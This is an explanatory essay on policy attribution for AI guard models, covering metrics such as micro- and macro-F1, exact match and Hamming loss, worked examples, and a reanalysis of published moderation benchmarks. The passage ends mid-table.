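# Naming the policy a harmful request violates, and why it is harder than detecting a violation

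## What it means to name the policy a request breaks

An organisation that offers an AI system to other people usually has a list of prohibited uses and a program that checks requests against it. Here, a *policy* is one written rule on such a list, although companies also use the word for the whole document. The program can perform *violation detection*, which means deciding whether a request breaks at least one policy, and *policy attribution*, which means naming the policy or policies it breaks. Detection is enough to block a request, but the organisation needs to know which policy was broken to explain the block to the user or send the case to the right team.

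The program is a classifier, and it is now often a language model itself. A *guard model* classifies requests or responses for safety and is separate from the model that answers the user.

### Who writes the lists

AI providers write the best-known policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has fifteen sections of prohibitions that apply to every user. Each section covers a topic such as weapons, privacy or fraud, and has its own bullet points. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are terser. Many entries are only a few words long, and one covers deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation together.

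Platforms have narrower concerns. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a pair of guard models, gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. A company that gives its own staff an AI assistant worries mostly about its secrets. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) presents nine policies for a technology company of this kind. One forbids asking for passwords, and another forbids asking for trade secrets or unreleased product details. A third forbids putting executable code in a request, which would be impractical for a public chatbot because programmers often paste code into their requests.

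Which policies a request violates depends on the list it is checked against. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same 62 image pairs under five policies. The share of images labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which prohibited even a kiss. Lists also change while a classifier is in use. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) records, among other changes, an approval requirement for intermediaries that give third parties access to its models.

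### Where the classifier sits

Operators can put the classifier before the answering model, after it, or in both places. Cisneros-Velarde puts it before, because a company may rent its main model from an outside supplier. If an employee pastes client data into a request, the supplier receives that data even if the model refuses to help. A classifier placed after the answering model checks the answer before the user sees it. The gpt-oss-safeguard models accept user messages, model answers or whole chats, and the prompt template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lets the operator choose whether the guard model assesses the user's last message or the AI's. OpenAI also offers prewritten teen-safety policies for filtering in real time and for later, offline analysis of what users have posted.

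What counts as a violation depends on when the guard checks the conversation. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained the guard models in *AdaGuard* to check AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. When a log contains only a user's request, the guard judges the request. When the log also contains the agent's actions, the guard judges the agent, which has committed no violation if it refused a malicious request. For the same conversation, a guard can therefore be right to name a policy before the agent responds and right to name none after the agent refuses.

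### Four policies and three requests

An invented list, much shorter than any real one, is enough to make the distinctions concrete.

1. **Credentials.** Users must not seek help in getting another person's password, login code or key without that person's permission.
2. **Fraud.** Users must not seek help in deceiving someone to get money, goods or access.
3. **Harassment.** Users must not seek help in threatening, insulting or repeatedly contacting a person to cause distress.
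4. **Personal data.** Users must not seek help in publishing another person's private details or passing them on.

Three requests arrive.

- **The staff notice.** "Write a notice warning our staff about fake bank emails that ask for their passwords."
- **The coworker insults.** "Write twenty insults I can text to my coworker, one an hour, until she quits."
- **The bank message.** "Write a text that looks like it comes from my ex's bank, so that she replies with her password."

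The staff notice breaks no policy, although it shares "bank", "fake" and "passwords" with requests that do. Test designers deliberately include such cases. One of Cisneros-Velarde's policies forbids asking for session cookies or session temporary files, and one of his compliant requests is to store some working files temporarily and delete them after two days. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) adds "distractor rules" to the list of rules instead. These concern the topic of a conversation, but nothing in the conversation breaks them. In one example, the chat is about location data and the distractor forbids recommending that anyone publish exact coordinates, but the chatbot never recommends this.

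The coworker insults break only the harassment policy. The bank message breaks both the credentials and fraud policies, because the user wants to get someone else's password by deceiving her. It doesn't break the personal data policy as written, which covers publishing or passing on a private detail but not obtaining one. If that policy also covered obtaining, the request would break it too. The text of the request doesn't show harassment either, though a reviewer who knew that the user had sent her forty messages that week might well add that policy.

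The bank message is harder to place on a real list. A reviewer could defend putting it in any of four sections of Anthropic's list. The fraud section covers phishing, the computer systems section covers gaining unauthorized access through social engineering, the disinformation section covers impersonating real people or entities, and the privacy section covers gaining access to private information without permission.

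### A yes, a name, or a set of names

For the bank message, a classifier that only detects violations returns "yes", and the same "yes" would do for the coworker insults.

A *single-label* classifier returns at most one policy name. In a worked example that UC San Diego gives developers, the prompt contains a single policy against asking for credentials or secret keys, and the guard model must return either 0 with no category or 1 with the category "secrets". One label is enough there because there is only one policy. With the four-policy list, the classifier would have to label the bank message as either credentials or fraud, even though the message violates both policies.

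A *multi-label* classifier can return any set of policy names, including the empty set. Meta's template has the model write "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if unsafe, a comma-separated list of the violated categories on the next. Feng and colleagues number the rules in the supplied policy list and have the model return the numbers of the broken ones, or a reserved marker if none is broken. Zhang and colleagues define the task as predicting which subset of rules 1 to K the conversation violates. With four policies, there are sixteen possible answers, compared with five for a single-label classifier and two for a plain yes or no.

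Cisneros-Velarde asks his classifiers for a list of violated policies, which could have any length, but he built his data so that every violating request breaks exactly one policy. He did this because requests at work tend to be short and about one task, and because he had written the nine policies so as not to overlap. Those are reasonable choices for a first benchmark, and he acknowledges the one-policy restriction as a limitation. This test can't show how a classifier handles the bank message.

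The policy named affects what an organisation does after it detects a violation. It determines what the user is told, and Cisneros-Velarde points out that someone who learns which policy a request broke can rewrite the request and send it again. This matters for an employee with legitimate work to do, and in some settings the law requires a statement of reasons. The name also affects the remedy. Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation with anything from a warning to termination of access, and OpenAI describes classifying its models' outputs against a detailed taxonomy to decide how best to respond. For some violations, the operator may have no control over escalation, as both companies report child sexual abuse material to outside bodies. The name also goes into the record, where a user who appeals, or an analyst counting fraud attempts by month, will take it as fact. If the classifier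 files the bank message under harassment, blocking it is still correct, but the user gets a warning about being rude and the fraud team never hears of the case.

### Fixed categories and policies in the prompt

Guard models get their definition of a violation in one of two ways. In the older method, people collect thousands of examples, label them under a set of policies and train a classifier on the labels. According to OpenAI's announcement, the classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. The categories are fixed after training, so changing them, or changing what counts as a violation within one, requires labelling and training again.

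In the newer method, the operator includes the written policies in every prompt, next to the content, and the model works from that text. Zhang and colleagues call this in-context policy guardrailing. An operator can add the word "obtaining" to the personal data policy by editing the prompt. In Feng and colleagues' work, a rule's number refers only to the list supplied with it, so rule 3 can be harassment for one customer and executable code for another.

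The two designs make "naming the policy" mean different things. Meta trained its Llama Guard 3 model on categories that include Non-Violent Crimes and Privacy, neither of which is on the four-policy list. A company using such a model would have to write a table translating the model's categories into its own policies, and no table could split requests labeled Non-Violent Crimes into credentials and fraud. The category list appears in the model's prompt, but Piao and colleagues report that while operators of Llama Guard can exempt a category, structural changes to the list need retraining.

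Putting a policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will name the policy a request breaks either, since some models of this type take a whole list of rules and return only a pass or a fail. These models are flexible, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform its own policy-reading models.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose a multi-label classifier handles the three requests like this.

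| Request | Correct answer | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice | none | credentials |
| Coworker insults | harassment | harassment |
| Bank message | credentials, fraud | fraud, personal data |

Take the yes-or-no question first. The classifier flagged all three requests, and two of them deserved it. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 2/3. *Recall* is the share of real violations that the classifier flagged, here 2/2. The staff notice is a *false alarm*, a compliant request flagged as breaking some policy. *F1* combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are. With TP for true positives (right flags), FP for false positives (wrong flags) and FN for false negatives (missed violations), the formula is

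F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

which gives 4/(4 + 1 + 0) = 0.80.

Attribution requires twelve decisions instead of three, one for each pair of request and policy. The same counts apply to each policy separately.

| Policy | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harassment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
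| Personal data | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| All pooled | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

*Micro-F1* is the F1 of the pooled row, 0.57. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) describes it as treating all predictions on all labels as one long vector. *Macro-F1* is 0.50, the plain average of the four F1 scores above the pooled row.

The two numbers are close here only because each policy comes up so rarely. If we added a hundred more requests like the coworker insults and the classifier named them all correctly, micro-F1 would jump to 204/207, or 0.99, while macro-F1 would stay at 0.50, because the classifier would still fail on credentials and personal data. *Large-Scale Online Semantic Indexing of Biomedical Articles* (2017) describes the same tendency for micro-F1 to depend mostly on frequent labels while macro-F1 favours rare ones. This matters a lot for a policy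 list, since the rare policies often cover the gravest harms.

Macro-F1 has its own weakness on small tests. If the classifier had answered only "fraud" for the bank message, the personal data row would contain only zeros and its F1 would be 0/0. Macro-F1 would then be 0.50 if the evaluator scored that as 0, 0.75 if they scored it as 1, and 0.67 if they left the policy out, even though the classifier's answers would be the same.

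*Exact match* counts a request as right only if the whole set of names is right. Only the coworker insults pass, so the score is 1/3. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) calls this measure multi-policy accuracy. *Ensemble Methods for Multi-label Classification* (2013) makes the standard objection that it penalizes an almost correct answer as much as a totally wrong one. In the example, if the classifier had answered "harassment" for the bank message, getting nothing right, exact match would still be 1/3, while micro-F1 would drop from 0.57 to 0.33. Zhang and colleagues also report more lenient scores, which tolerate a few errors in proportion to the number of broken rules. At their loosest setting, an answer for a conversation that breaks six rules can miss one name and wrongly add another and still count as right. For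 a request that breaks only two, the allowance rounds down to zero.

Exact match can also overstate a classifier's ability. Returning the empty set for a compliant request counts as a match, so a classifier that never flags anything scores as high as the share of compliant requests in the test. Feng and colleagues' results include nearly this case, on a test set called DynaBench in which 276 of 543 examples are compliant. A model named Laya, in a setup that truncated its inputs, detected about 2% of the violations but scored 49.9% on exact match. Its micro-F1 was 3.4%, because micro-F1 gives no credit for correctly returning the empty set.

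Simple accuracy over the individual decisions overstates performance even more. The classifier in the example got nine of its twelve decisions right, or 75%, mostly by not naming obviously irrelevant policies. This effect grows with the length of the list. *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports per-label accuracy of about 0.97 for a model that labels text with sentiments, though its exact match was around 0.31.

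*Violated-policy recall*, the share of violating requests for which the classifier names the correct policy, is the measure closest to what a moderation team wants to know. It excludes the staff notice, which violates nothing, and counts the coworker insults as a success. The definition doesn't specify whether the classifier must name every policy a request breaks. If one correct name is enough, the bank message also counts and the score is 2/2; otherwise, the score is 1/2. This ambiguity disappears when each request breaks a single policy, but the question of how to treat extra names remains. Cisneros-Velarde gives no credit for the right policy if the classifier also names a wrong one. Ordinary per-policy recall would credit the classifier with finding the fraud in the bank message, but his stricter count would not, because the classifier also wrongly named "personal data".

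## Why the exact answer is harder than the yes-or-no answer

Number the policies on a list from 1 to K. The correct answer for a request is then a row of K ones and zeros, y = (y₁, y₂, …, y_K), with a 1 for every policy the request breaks. On the four-policy list, the bank message is (1, 1, 0, 0), the coworker insults are (0, 0, 1, 0) and the staff notice is (0, 0, 0, 0). An *attributor*, meaning a classifier that does policy attribution, has to return the whole row. A *detector* has to return a single value computed from it:

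v = y₁ OR y₂ OR … OR y_K,

which is 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, use exactly this rule to label images: an image is unsafe if any of seven category policies blocks it.

If an attributor's row is right, the OR of that row is right too. Answering "yes" whenever the row contains a 1 therefore turns any attributor into a detector that is right at least as often as the attributor is on exact match. But the OR can be right when the row is wrong. If an attributor labels the bank message as harassment, its row is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the OR of that row is still the correct 1.

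The whole gap comes from violating requests. On a compliant request, only the all-zero row gives "no", so the detector is right exactly when the attributor is. This gives an identity:

detection accuracy − exact match = the share of all requests that break some policy and get flagged with the wrong set of names.

A model can flag every violation and still rarely name the exact policy. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) had the model Laya check 3,302 sentences against Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. Given only the written policies, Laya flagged 100% of the violating sentences but scored 6.2% on exact match. Its detection accuracy was a mediocre 59.3%. These figures are consistent with a model that flagged practically every sentence, which would give it near-perfect recall even if it could not tell violations from acceptable sentences.

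### Counting the possible answers

| Policies on the list | Detection | Single-label | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 10 | 512 |
| 41 | 2 | 42 | about 2.2 trillion |
| K | 2 | K + 1 | 2^K |

Zhang and Zhou's *A Review on Multi-Label Learning Algorithms* calls the exponential growth in the number of possible label sets the key challenge of learning from multi-label data, and notes that 20 labels already allow more than a million sets.

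The counts overstate the difficulty, though. Copying a nine-digit binary number is easy, even though there are 512 possible answers. A classifier that decides each of nine policies separately makes nine decisions rather than searching through 512 sets. Most of the sets may also never occur. Zhang and Zhou define *label diversity* as the number of distinct sets that occur in a dataset. It is 10 for Cisneros-Velarde's nine-policy benchmark, where each violating request breaks one policy.

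Detection leaves more room for error than attribution. When a request breaks at least one policy on a nine-policy list, 511 of the 512 possible rows of yes-or-no answers give the correct detection, but only one gives the correct attribution. In the other 510 of those 511 rows, the attribution is wrong, but a detector built from it still gives the right answer, so the error can't be seen from the detector's output.

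### How errors add up

Suppose a classifier decides each policy correctly 95% of the time and its errors on different policies are independent. It gets all K policies right, an exact match, with probability 0.95^K. That is 63% for 9 policies and 12% for 41. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues, 2020) notes more generally that an entirely correct prediction "becomes very unlikely with increasing K". To reach 95% exact match, this classifier would need to be right 99.4% of the time on each of 9 policies, or nearly 99.9% on each of 41.

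False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each policy check wrongly fires on 5% of compliant requests, a compliant request passes all nine checks only 63% of the time, so the system wrongly flags 37% of compliant requests. With 41 checks, it wrongly flags 88%. Checking every policy in turn therefore makes the system worse at detecting violations as well as at naming the policy violated.

On violating requests, the same false alarms make the detector look better. Suppose a request breaks one policy, and the classifier misses that policy 5% of the time. The detector misses the request only if the check for that policy fails and no other check raises a false alarm. With nine policies and a 5% false-alarm rate for each check, the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95^8, or about 3.3%.

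| | 9 policies | 41 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 63% | 12% |
| Compliant requests flagged | 37% | 88% |
| Violating requests flagged | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| Detection accuracy, if half of requests are compliant | 80% | 56% |

The detector necessarily scores higher than the attributor in both columns. But with 41 policies it does only slightly better than chance, and much of its 99.4% recall comes from checks that fired by accident.

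Real errors aren't independent. A classifier that reacts to words may wrongly flag the staff notice for both credentials and fraud. When errors are concentrated in a few requests, more of the other requests have every label right. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, prove that, whatever the correlation, the share of requests with at least one wrong decision lies between the average error rate per label and K times that rate, where K is the number of labels.

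If a classifier has a 5% error rate on each of nine policies, its exact-match rate can be anywhere from 55% to 95%. It is 95% if all nine decisions are wrong on the same 5% of requests, and 55% if no request has more than one error. For 41 policies the limits are 0% and 95%, so the error rate barely constrains exact match. Similarly, nine checks that each wrongly flag 5% of compliant requests will together flag between 5% and 45% of them.

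Zhang and colleagues' SafePyramid results allow a rough check of whether independence is a reasonable guess. They tested GPT-5.5 at three levels of difficulty: rules that stand alone, rules with exceptions and conditions, and rules rewritten in the vocabulary of a fictional framework. Besides exact match, they report a disagreement rate, which is the number of wrong and missing names divided by the number of rules that appear in the model's answer, the answer key, or both. If we assume that wrong and missing names are equally common, we can calculate an error rate per rule from the disagreement rate and the average number of broken rules.

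| Level | Rules per policy | Estimated error per rule | Exact match if errors were independent | Actual exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone rules | 16.1 | 3.7% | 54% | 54.0% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 3.6% | 35% | 35.3% |
| Fictional framework | 33.0 | 7.5% | 8% | 12.9% |

The match at the first two levels is surprisingly close. It also suggests that the drop from 54% to 35% could come from the number of rules, since the error per rule barely changed and a longer list of equally hard rules would have produced about the same drop. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty that exceptions and conditions add. On the fictional frameworks, the model did better than it would have if its errors were independent. Even if every error there were a missing name, the prediction under independence would rise only to about 11%, so the errors were probably concentrated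 in the harder conversations.

### The best answer depends on the score

The arithmetic above assumes that each decision has a right answer, but even a careful reader can't always be sure which policies a request violates. Suppose 40% of qualified reviewers would file a request under policy A only, 30% under policy B only, and 30% under both. Detection is settled because every reviewer agrees that the request violates at least one policy. But no classifier that names the policies will match a randomly chosen reviewer more than 40% of the time on average.

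The answer the attributor should give depends on how we score it. *Hamming loss* is the fraction of policy decisions that are wrong, so lower is better. The options over these two policies are as follows.

| Answer | Chance of exact match | Expected Hamming loss |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B only | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Naming both A and B gets one of the two decisions wrong in 70% of cases and never gets both wrong, so its Hamming loss is 0.7/2 = 0.35. Naming A alone gets one decision wrong when the truth is both (30% of cases) and two wrong when the truth is B only (another 30%), so its Hamming loss is (0.3 + 2 × 0.3)/2 = 0.45. Naming both is therefore better under Hamming loss, although naming A alone is better under exact match.

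Dembczyński and colleagues explain why Hamming loss and exact match can favour different answers. To minimise Hamming loss, a classifier needs only the probability of each label taken separately. Here A applies with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.6, both above one half, so it should name both. To maximise exact match, it needs the most probable *set* of labels, which the separate probabilities don't determine. The same answer is best for both scores if the labels are independent given the request, or if one set has a probability of at least one half. The scores therefore conflict only on ambiguous requests.

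Dembczyński and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the best answer for Hamming loss can give up almost 50 percentage points of exact match. The best answer for exact match can raise Hamming loss by almost (K − 2)/(K + 2) for K policies, which is 0.64 for nine. F1 is a third standard, and *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) proves that optimising exact match can do badly on that too. In the example, F1 computed for the single request favours the same answer as Hamming loss, with an expected 0.77 for naming both policies against 0.60 for A alone.

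In theory, an operator who cares about Hamming loss needs only to train a separate classifier for each policy. But *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) notes that in dozens of published results, joint models outperform separate ones even on Hamming loss. A possible reason, according to Dembczyński and colleagues, is that when two labels depend on similar features of the input, examples of one help the model learn the other. Credentials and fraud seem to be such a pair, since phishing requests are examples of both.

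Attribution scores can also favour a different answer from detection. Suppose instead that a request violates no policy with probability 0.4, only A with probability 0.3, and only B with probability 0.3. The empty set is the most probable, so exact match favours naming no policy. Hamming loss favours the same answer because neither policy's probability reaches one half. But there's a 60% chance that the request violates some policy, so a detector scored on accuracy should flag it. An attributor tuned perfectly to either attribution score would let it through. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe a starker case with three labels, in which each label is more likely than not to apply, yet the best answer for exact match is no labels.

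This is consistent with the OR argument. On that request, the attributor and the detector derived from it are both right 40% of the time. A detector built specifically for detection would be right 60% of the time.

### Objections to the ordering

A separately built detector can also be worse than an attributor, because the OR argument only covers the detector made from an attributor's own answers. Song and colleagues tested image guards on 265 pictures, nearly all of which were allowed under some policies and blocked under others. They report F1 and a policy shift score, which gives credit only when a model correctly handles the change of verdict on the same image. One specialised guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, averaged 59.2 on F1 and 3.2 on the policy shift score, both out of 100. It could often detect a risky picture, but it hardly ever changed its verdict when the policy changed.

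An attributor that did apply the written policies could easily beat a detector like that on the yes-or-no question. An operator who had both should discard the detector and flag a request whenever the attributor names at least one violated policy. The claim is therefore that, given the same information, the best possible detector is at least as accurate on the yes-or-no question as the best possible attributor is on exact match.

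A yes-or-no question about one policy can be easier than the general question, although answering correctly for every policy can't be. "Does this request contain executable code?" is easier than "Does this request break any of our nine policies?", which includes the code question along with eight others. An operator who cares about one grave policy far more than the rest has good reason to ask about that policy alone. A correct "yes" to that narrow question is enough to establish a violation, but a correct "no" rules one out only if the answers for all the other policies are also "no".

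Another objection is that naming policies might be a good way to detect violations. Someone who checks each policy in turn may notice violations that a quick overall judgement would miss. If so, naming the policy would be a step towards detecting the violation, and it would be odd to call it the harder task.

The evidence is mixed. Cisneros-Velarde compared one prompt containing all nine policies with nine separate prompts, one per policy. With separate prompts, the share of requests that gpt-oss-120B, the largest model he tested, answered fully correctly fell from 55% to 28%. Its detection accuracy, which counts a violation flagged under the wrong policy as correct, fell from 72% to 67%. It flagged 59% of compliant requests, up from 46%. Independent false alarms on about 9.5% of requests per policy would be enough to produce the 59% rate. Three of the smaller models flagged every request.

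The results changed for some models when Cisneros-Velarde reworded the questions to ask whether a step-by-step plan for fulfilling the request was *associated* with the action that the policy forbids. With this wording, switching from the single prompt to the policy-by-policy method raised Llama 3.3 70B's detection accuracy from 60% to 69% and its share of fully correct answers from 26% to 50%. The same switch lowered Mistral 7B's detection accuracy from 74% to 59%.

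Zhang and colleagues also compared judging one rule at a time with reading the full list, but they scored exact match rather than detection. Judging one rule at a time raised GPT-5.5's exact match from 35.3% to 51.5% on rules with exceptions and conditions, but lowered it from 54.0% to 47.8% on standalone rules. The gain may partly reflect help from the evaluators, who had already gathered the context relevant to each rule. A model reading the full list has to find that context itself.

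Checking policies one by one sometimes improves detection and sometimes produces many false alarms. Even where it improves detection, naming the violated policies is still at least as hard as detecting a violation. The improved detector flags a request if any of the individual policy checks does, so its yes-or-no answer is correct whenever all of those checks are correct.

### Harmfulness and kinds of harm inside the model

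Research on the internals of language models offers a possible reason why they can detect a violation more easily than they can name the policy violated. At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *direction* is a fixed pattern in those numbers, and researchers can measure how strongly a prompt's activations line up with it.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) fits one harm direction per layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts show almost no alignment with this direction in the first eight or so layers. Their alignment then rises steadily through the middle layers and is strong by the end, while benign prompts stay near zero on average. The pattern held in four model families and across diverse kinds of harm. A single alignment score per layer can therefore separate harmful prompts from benign ones fairly well, but it doesn't indicate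 which policy a harmful prompt violates.

Different kinds of harm produce different patterns in a model's activations, but these patterns overlap a lot. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, for harms such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The resulting 55 directions fit into a space of very few dimensions. Pushing the model's activations along the dominant direction of that space nearly eliminated harmful behaviour with little loss of usefulness.

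Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tried to separate the signal for each category of harm from the signal for harm in general. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts with similar topics and wording, one harmful and one harmless. One pair consists of requests for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for illegal cannabis and the other for heirloom tomatoes. The average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless prompts gave a direction for each category, and a mixed set of pairs from all the categories gave a direction for harm in general. They then subtracted from each category's direction its component along the general direction. The remainder, called the *category residual*, is at right angles to the general direction.

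If the separation were clean, a residual would carry only the topic. To test this, Park and colleagues added residuals to the activations of harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for hate and adult content often made the model answer yes, while several others had little or no effect. The categories ranked in much the same order in all three models. Although the residuals had no alignment with the general harm direction at the layer where the researchers added them, most increased the activations' alignment with it in later layers.

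The two kinds of signal are therefore only partly separate. A shared signal covers much of the yes-or-no question, while the category signals add information about the kind of harm and also influence the judgement that something is harmful. This is consistent with detection being easier but doesn't prove it, because none of the three studies asked a model to name a policy. Park and colleagues also used only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a single set of categories, which are broader than many written policies.

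A general sense of harm also helps a detector only when the listed policies are about harm. Cisneros-Velarde's policy against executable code forbids requests that most models would classify as entirely harmless. A detector can't use a general sense of harm to find violations of such a policy, so it has to apply the rule as written, just as an attributor does.

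## How large the gap is in published tests

Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark measures the gap most directly, because it counts violations flagged under the wrong policy separately from violations missed entirely. It has 225 requests, 25 for each of nine policies, and 10 to 14 of each 25 violate the policy. People wrote all the requests, and some of the violating ones use jailbreak tricks, such as having the user mention his high rank in the company. Cisneros-Velarde tested six open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters and prompted each in 13 ways.

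### Nine policies in one prompt

He sorts the 225 requests into five groups. A compliant request is either a true negative (TN, passed) or a false positive (FP, flagged). A violating request is a true positive (TP) if the model named the correct policy and no other, a false negative (FN) if the model called it compliant, and an FN* if the model flagged it but named at least one wrong policy.

TP and FN* together are the violations that a plain detector would have caught. With all nine policies in one prompt, gpt-oss-120B had 26.22% of all requests in TP, 3.56% in FN and 16.89% in FN*. These add up to 46.67%, the share of requests that are violations. So

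share of violations flagged = (26.22 + 16.89) / 46.67 = 92%,

share named correctly = 26.22 / 46.67 = 56%.

The same calculation works for four of the other models.

| Model, single prompt | Violations flagged | Named correctly | Compliant requests flagged | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 92% | 56% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 22% | 71% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 29% | 83% | 23% |
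| Mistral 7B | 88% | 36% | 38% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 29% | 98% | 15% |

The row for the sixth model, Gemma 3 1B, cannot be correct, because it lists 99% of requests as FN* although fewer than half are violations. A few rows for the more complicated methods have similar errors.

A request counts as FN* if the model names even one wrong policy alongside the right one, so gpt-oss-120B may have included the right policy in its answer for anywhere from 56% to 92% of the violations. The published figures can't narrow that range. The lower figure is the relevant one for an operator who wants to tell the user which rule to avoid breaking.

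Llama 3.3 70B flagged 96% of the violations, more than gpt-oss-120B did, but it also flagged 71% of the compliant requests, so the 96% is weak evidence that it detects violations well. Gemma 3 4B caught every violation by flagging all but three of the 225 requests.

Mistral 7B got the yes-or-no question right for 74% of requests and gpt-oss-120B for 72%, which is no real difference on a test this small. But gpt-oss-120B named the correct policy for 59 of the 105 violations and Mistral for only 38, a difference of 20 percentage points. An operator who tested the two only as detectors would have had no reason to prefer gpt-oss-120B.

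### Thirteen ways to ask

The other twelve methods check one policy at a time. The simplest uses nine separate yes-or-no questions. Cisneros-Velarde varied these questions by asking about *association* with the forbidden action, about a step-by-step plan for fulfilling the request, or about both.

He also tried two methods in which the model argues both sides. In the *two arguments* method, the model writes a short case that the request complies and a short case that it doesn't, then reads both and decides. In the *convincing decision* method, the model first checks whether each argument is convincing. If only one is, that argument determines the answer. If neither is, the model answers the plain question, and if both are, it weighs them as in the two-arguments method. For nine policies, the convincing decision method takes 36 to 45 calls to the model per request, compared with 27 for two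 arguments, nine for the plain questions and one for the single prompt.

For gpt-oss-120B, the extra calls were worse than useless.

| Method, gpt-oss-120B | Violations flagged | Named correctly | Compliant requests flagged | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All policies in one prompt | 92% | 56% | 46% | 55% |
| One at a time | 97% | 12% | 59% | 28% |
| One at a time, both variations | 82% | 17% | 56% | 32% |
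| Two arguments | 98% | 10% | 65% | 24% |
| Convincing decision | 96% | 9% | 68% | 21% |

Some of this drop comes from the scoring. Nine separate questions give the model nine chances to add a wrong name, and one wrong name moves a request from TP to FN*. The model can compare the policies and pick the best fit when they are all in one prompt, but with separate questions it might correctly answer yes for the password policy and then also answer yes for the policy on sensitive data, without comparing the two. A more lenient count would probably show a smaller drop, but false alarms would still rise from 46% to between 56% and 68% for the methods in the table.

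Changing the wording of the question had a large effect on small models, mostly by changing how readily they flagged anything. Llama 3.1 8B flagged every request when asked the plain question one policy at a time. When the question was about association, it flagged 53% of violations and 44% of compliant requests. With both variations, it flagged 30% of violations and 19% of compliant requests. In both cases it was still not much more likely to flag a violation than a compliant request. Its exact match nevertheless rose from 0% to 45% and then to 53%, largely because it flagged fewer requests and more than half of the requests in the test are compliant.

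### A filter that does nothing

A program that calls every request compliant would get 120 of the 225 requests right, or 53.33%. (The counts in the paper's text differ by one request, which would make it 52.89%.) The best exact-match score in the study is gpt-oss-120B's 55.11%, or 124 requests. That lead of four requests is well within the sampling error, which is about 6.5 points either way for a score near 55% on 225 requests. The score is also the highest of 78 combinations of model and method tested on the same requests, and selecting the highest tends to overstate its true accuracy.

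gpt-oss-120B still caught 97 of 105 violations, while a program that flags nothing catches none. Exact match obscures this difference because it gives the same credit for passing a compliant request as for naming a violated policy. Macro-F1 is more informative because a program that flags nothing scores zero on it, while gpt-oss-120B scores 0.40.

The do-nothing score undercuts much of Cisneros-Velarde's case for small models. He points out that Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B both reach 53.33%, close behind a model many times their size, but a model that flagged nothing would get the same score. Gemma 3 1B came close to doing that. With the two-arguments method and both variations, it flagged 8 of the 225 requests. Six of those were violations, and it named the correct policy for two. He also cites its score as evidence that a smaller model can beat a larger one from the same family, since Gemma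 3 4B's best score was only 33%. But the 4B model caught far more violations in that run, flagging 58% of them.

Llama 3.1 8B has a better claim. In the earlier preprint, Cisneros-Velarde reported no F1 scores, so the argument for small models rested on accuracy. The final version adds macro-F1, and the 8B model's best score, 0.36, beats the 0.27 of the 70B model. Both models did best when judging one policy at a time with both variations, so their errors are easy to compare:

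| Model | Violations flagged (of 105) | Named correctly | Compliant requests flagged (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 30 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 23 | 23 |

The larger model caught 41 more violations than the smaller one but raised 14 more false alarms. Most operators worried about leaked secrets would accept the extra false alarms, even though the smaller model scores higher on both exact match and macro-F1. The smaller model named the correct policy for 72% of the violations it flagged, compared with 41% for the larger, but it may have flagged only the obvious ones.

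Cisneros-Velarde suggests the two-arguments method with both variations as a last option for small models. With that method, Llama 3.1 8B caught 9 of 105 violations and Gemma 3 1B caught 6. An operator who chose it for its accuracy would miss more than 90% of violations.

### Policies that a model never names

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for nine policies, and those scores vary greatly. These are the scores for three of the models, each with the method that gave it the highest macro-F1.

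| Policy forbids | gpt-oss-120B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting passwords | 0.64 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Requesting session cookies or files | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Including executable code | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
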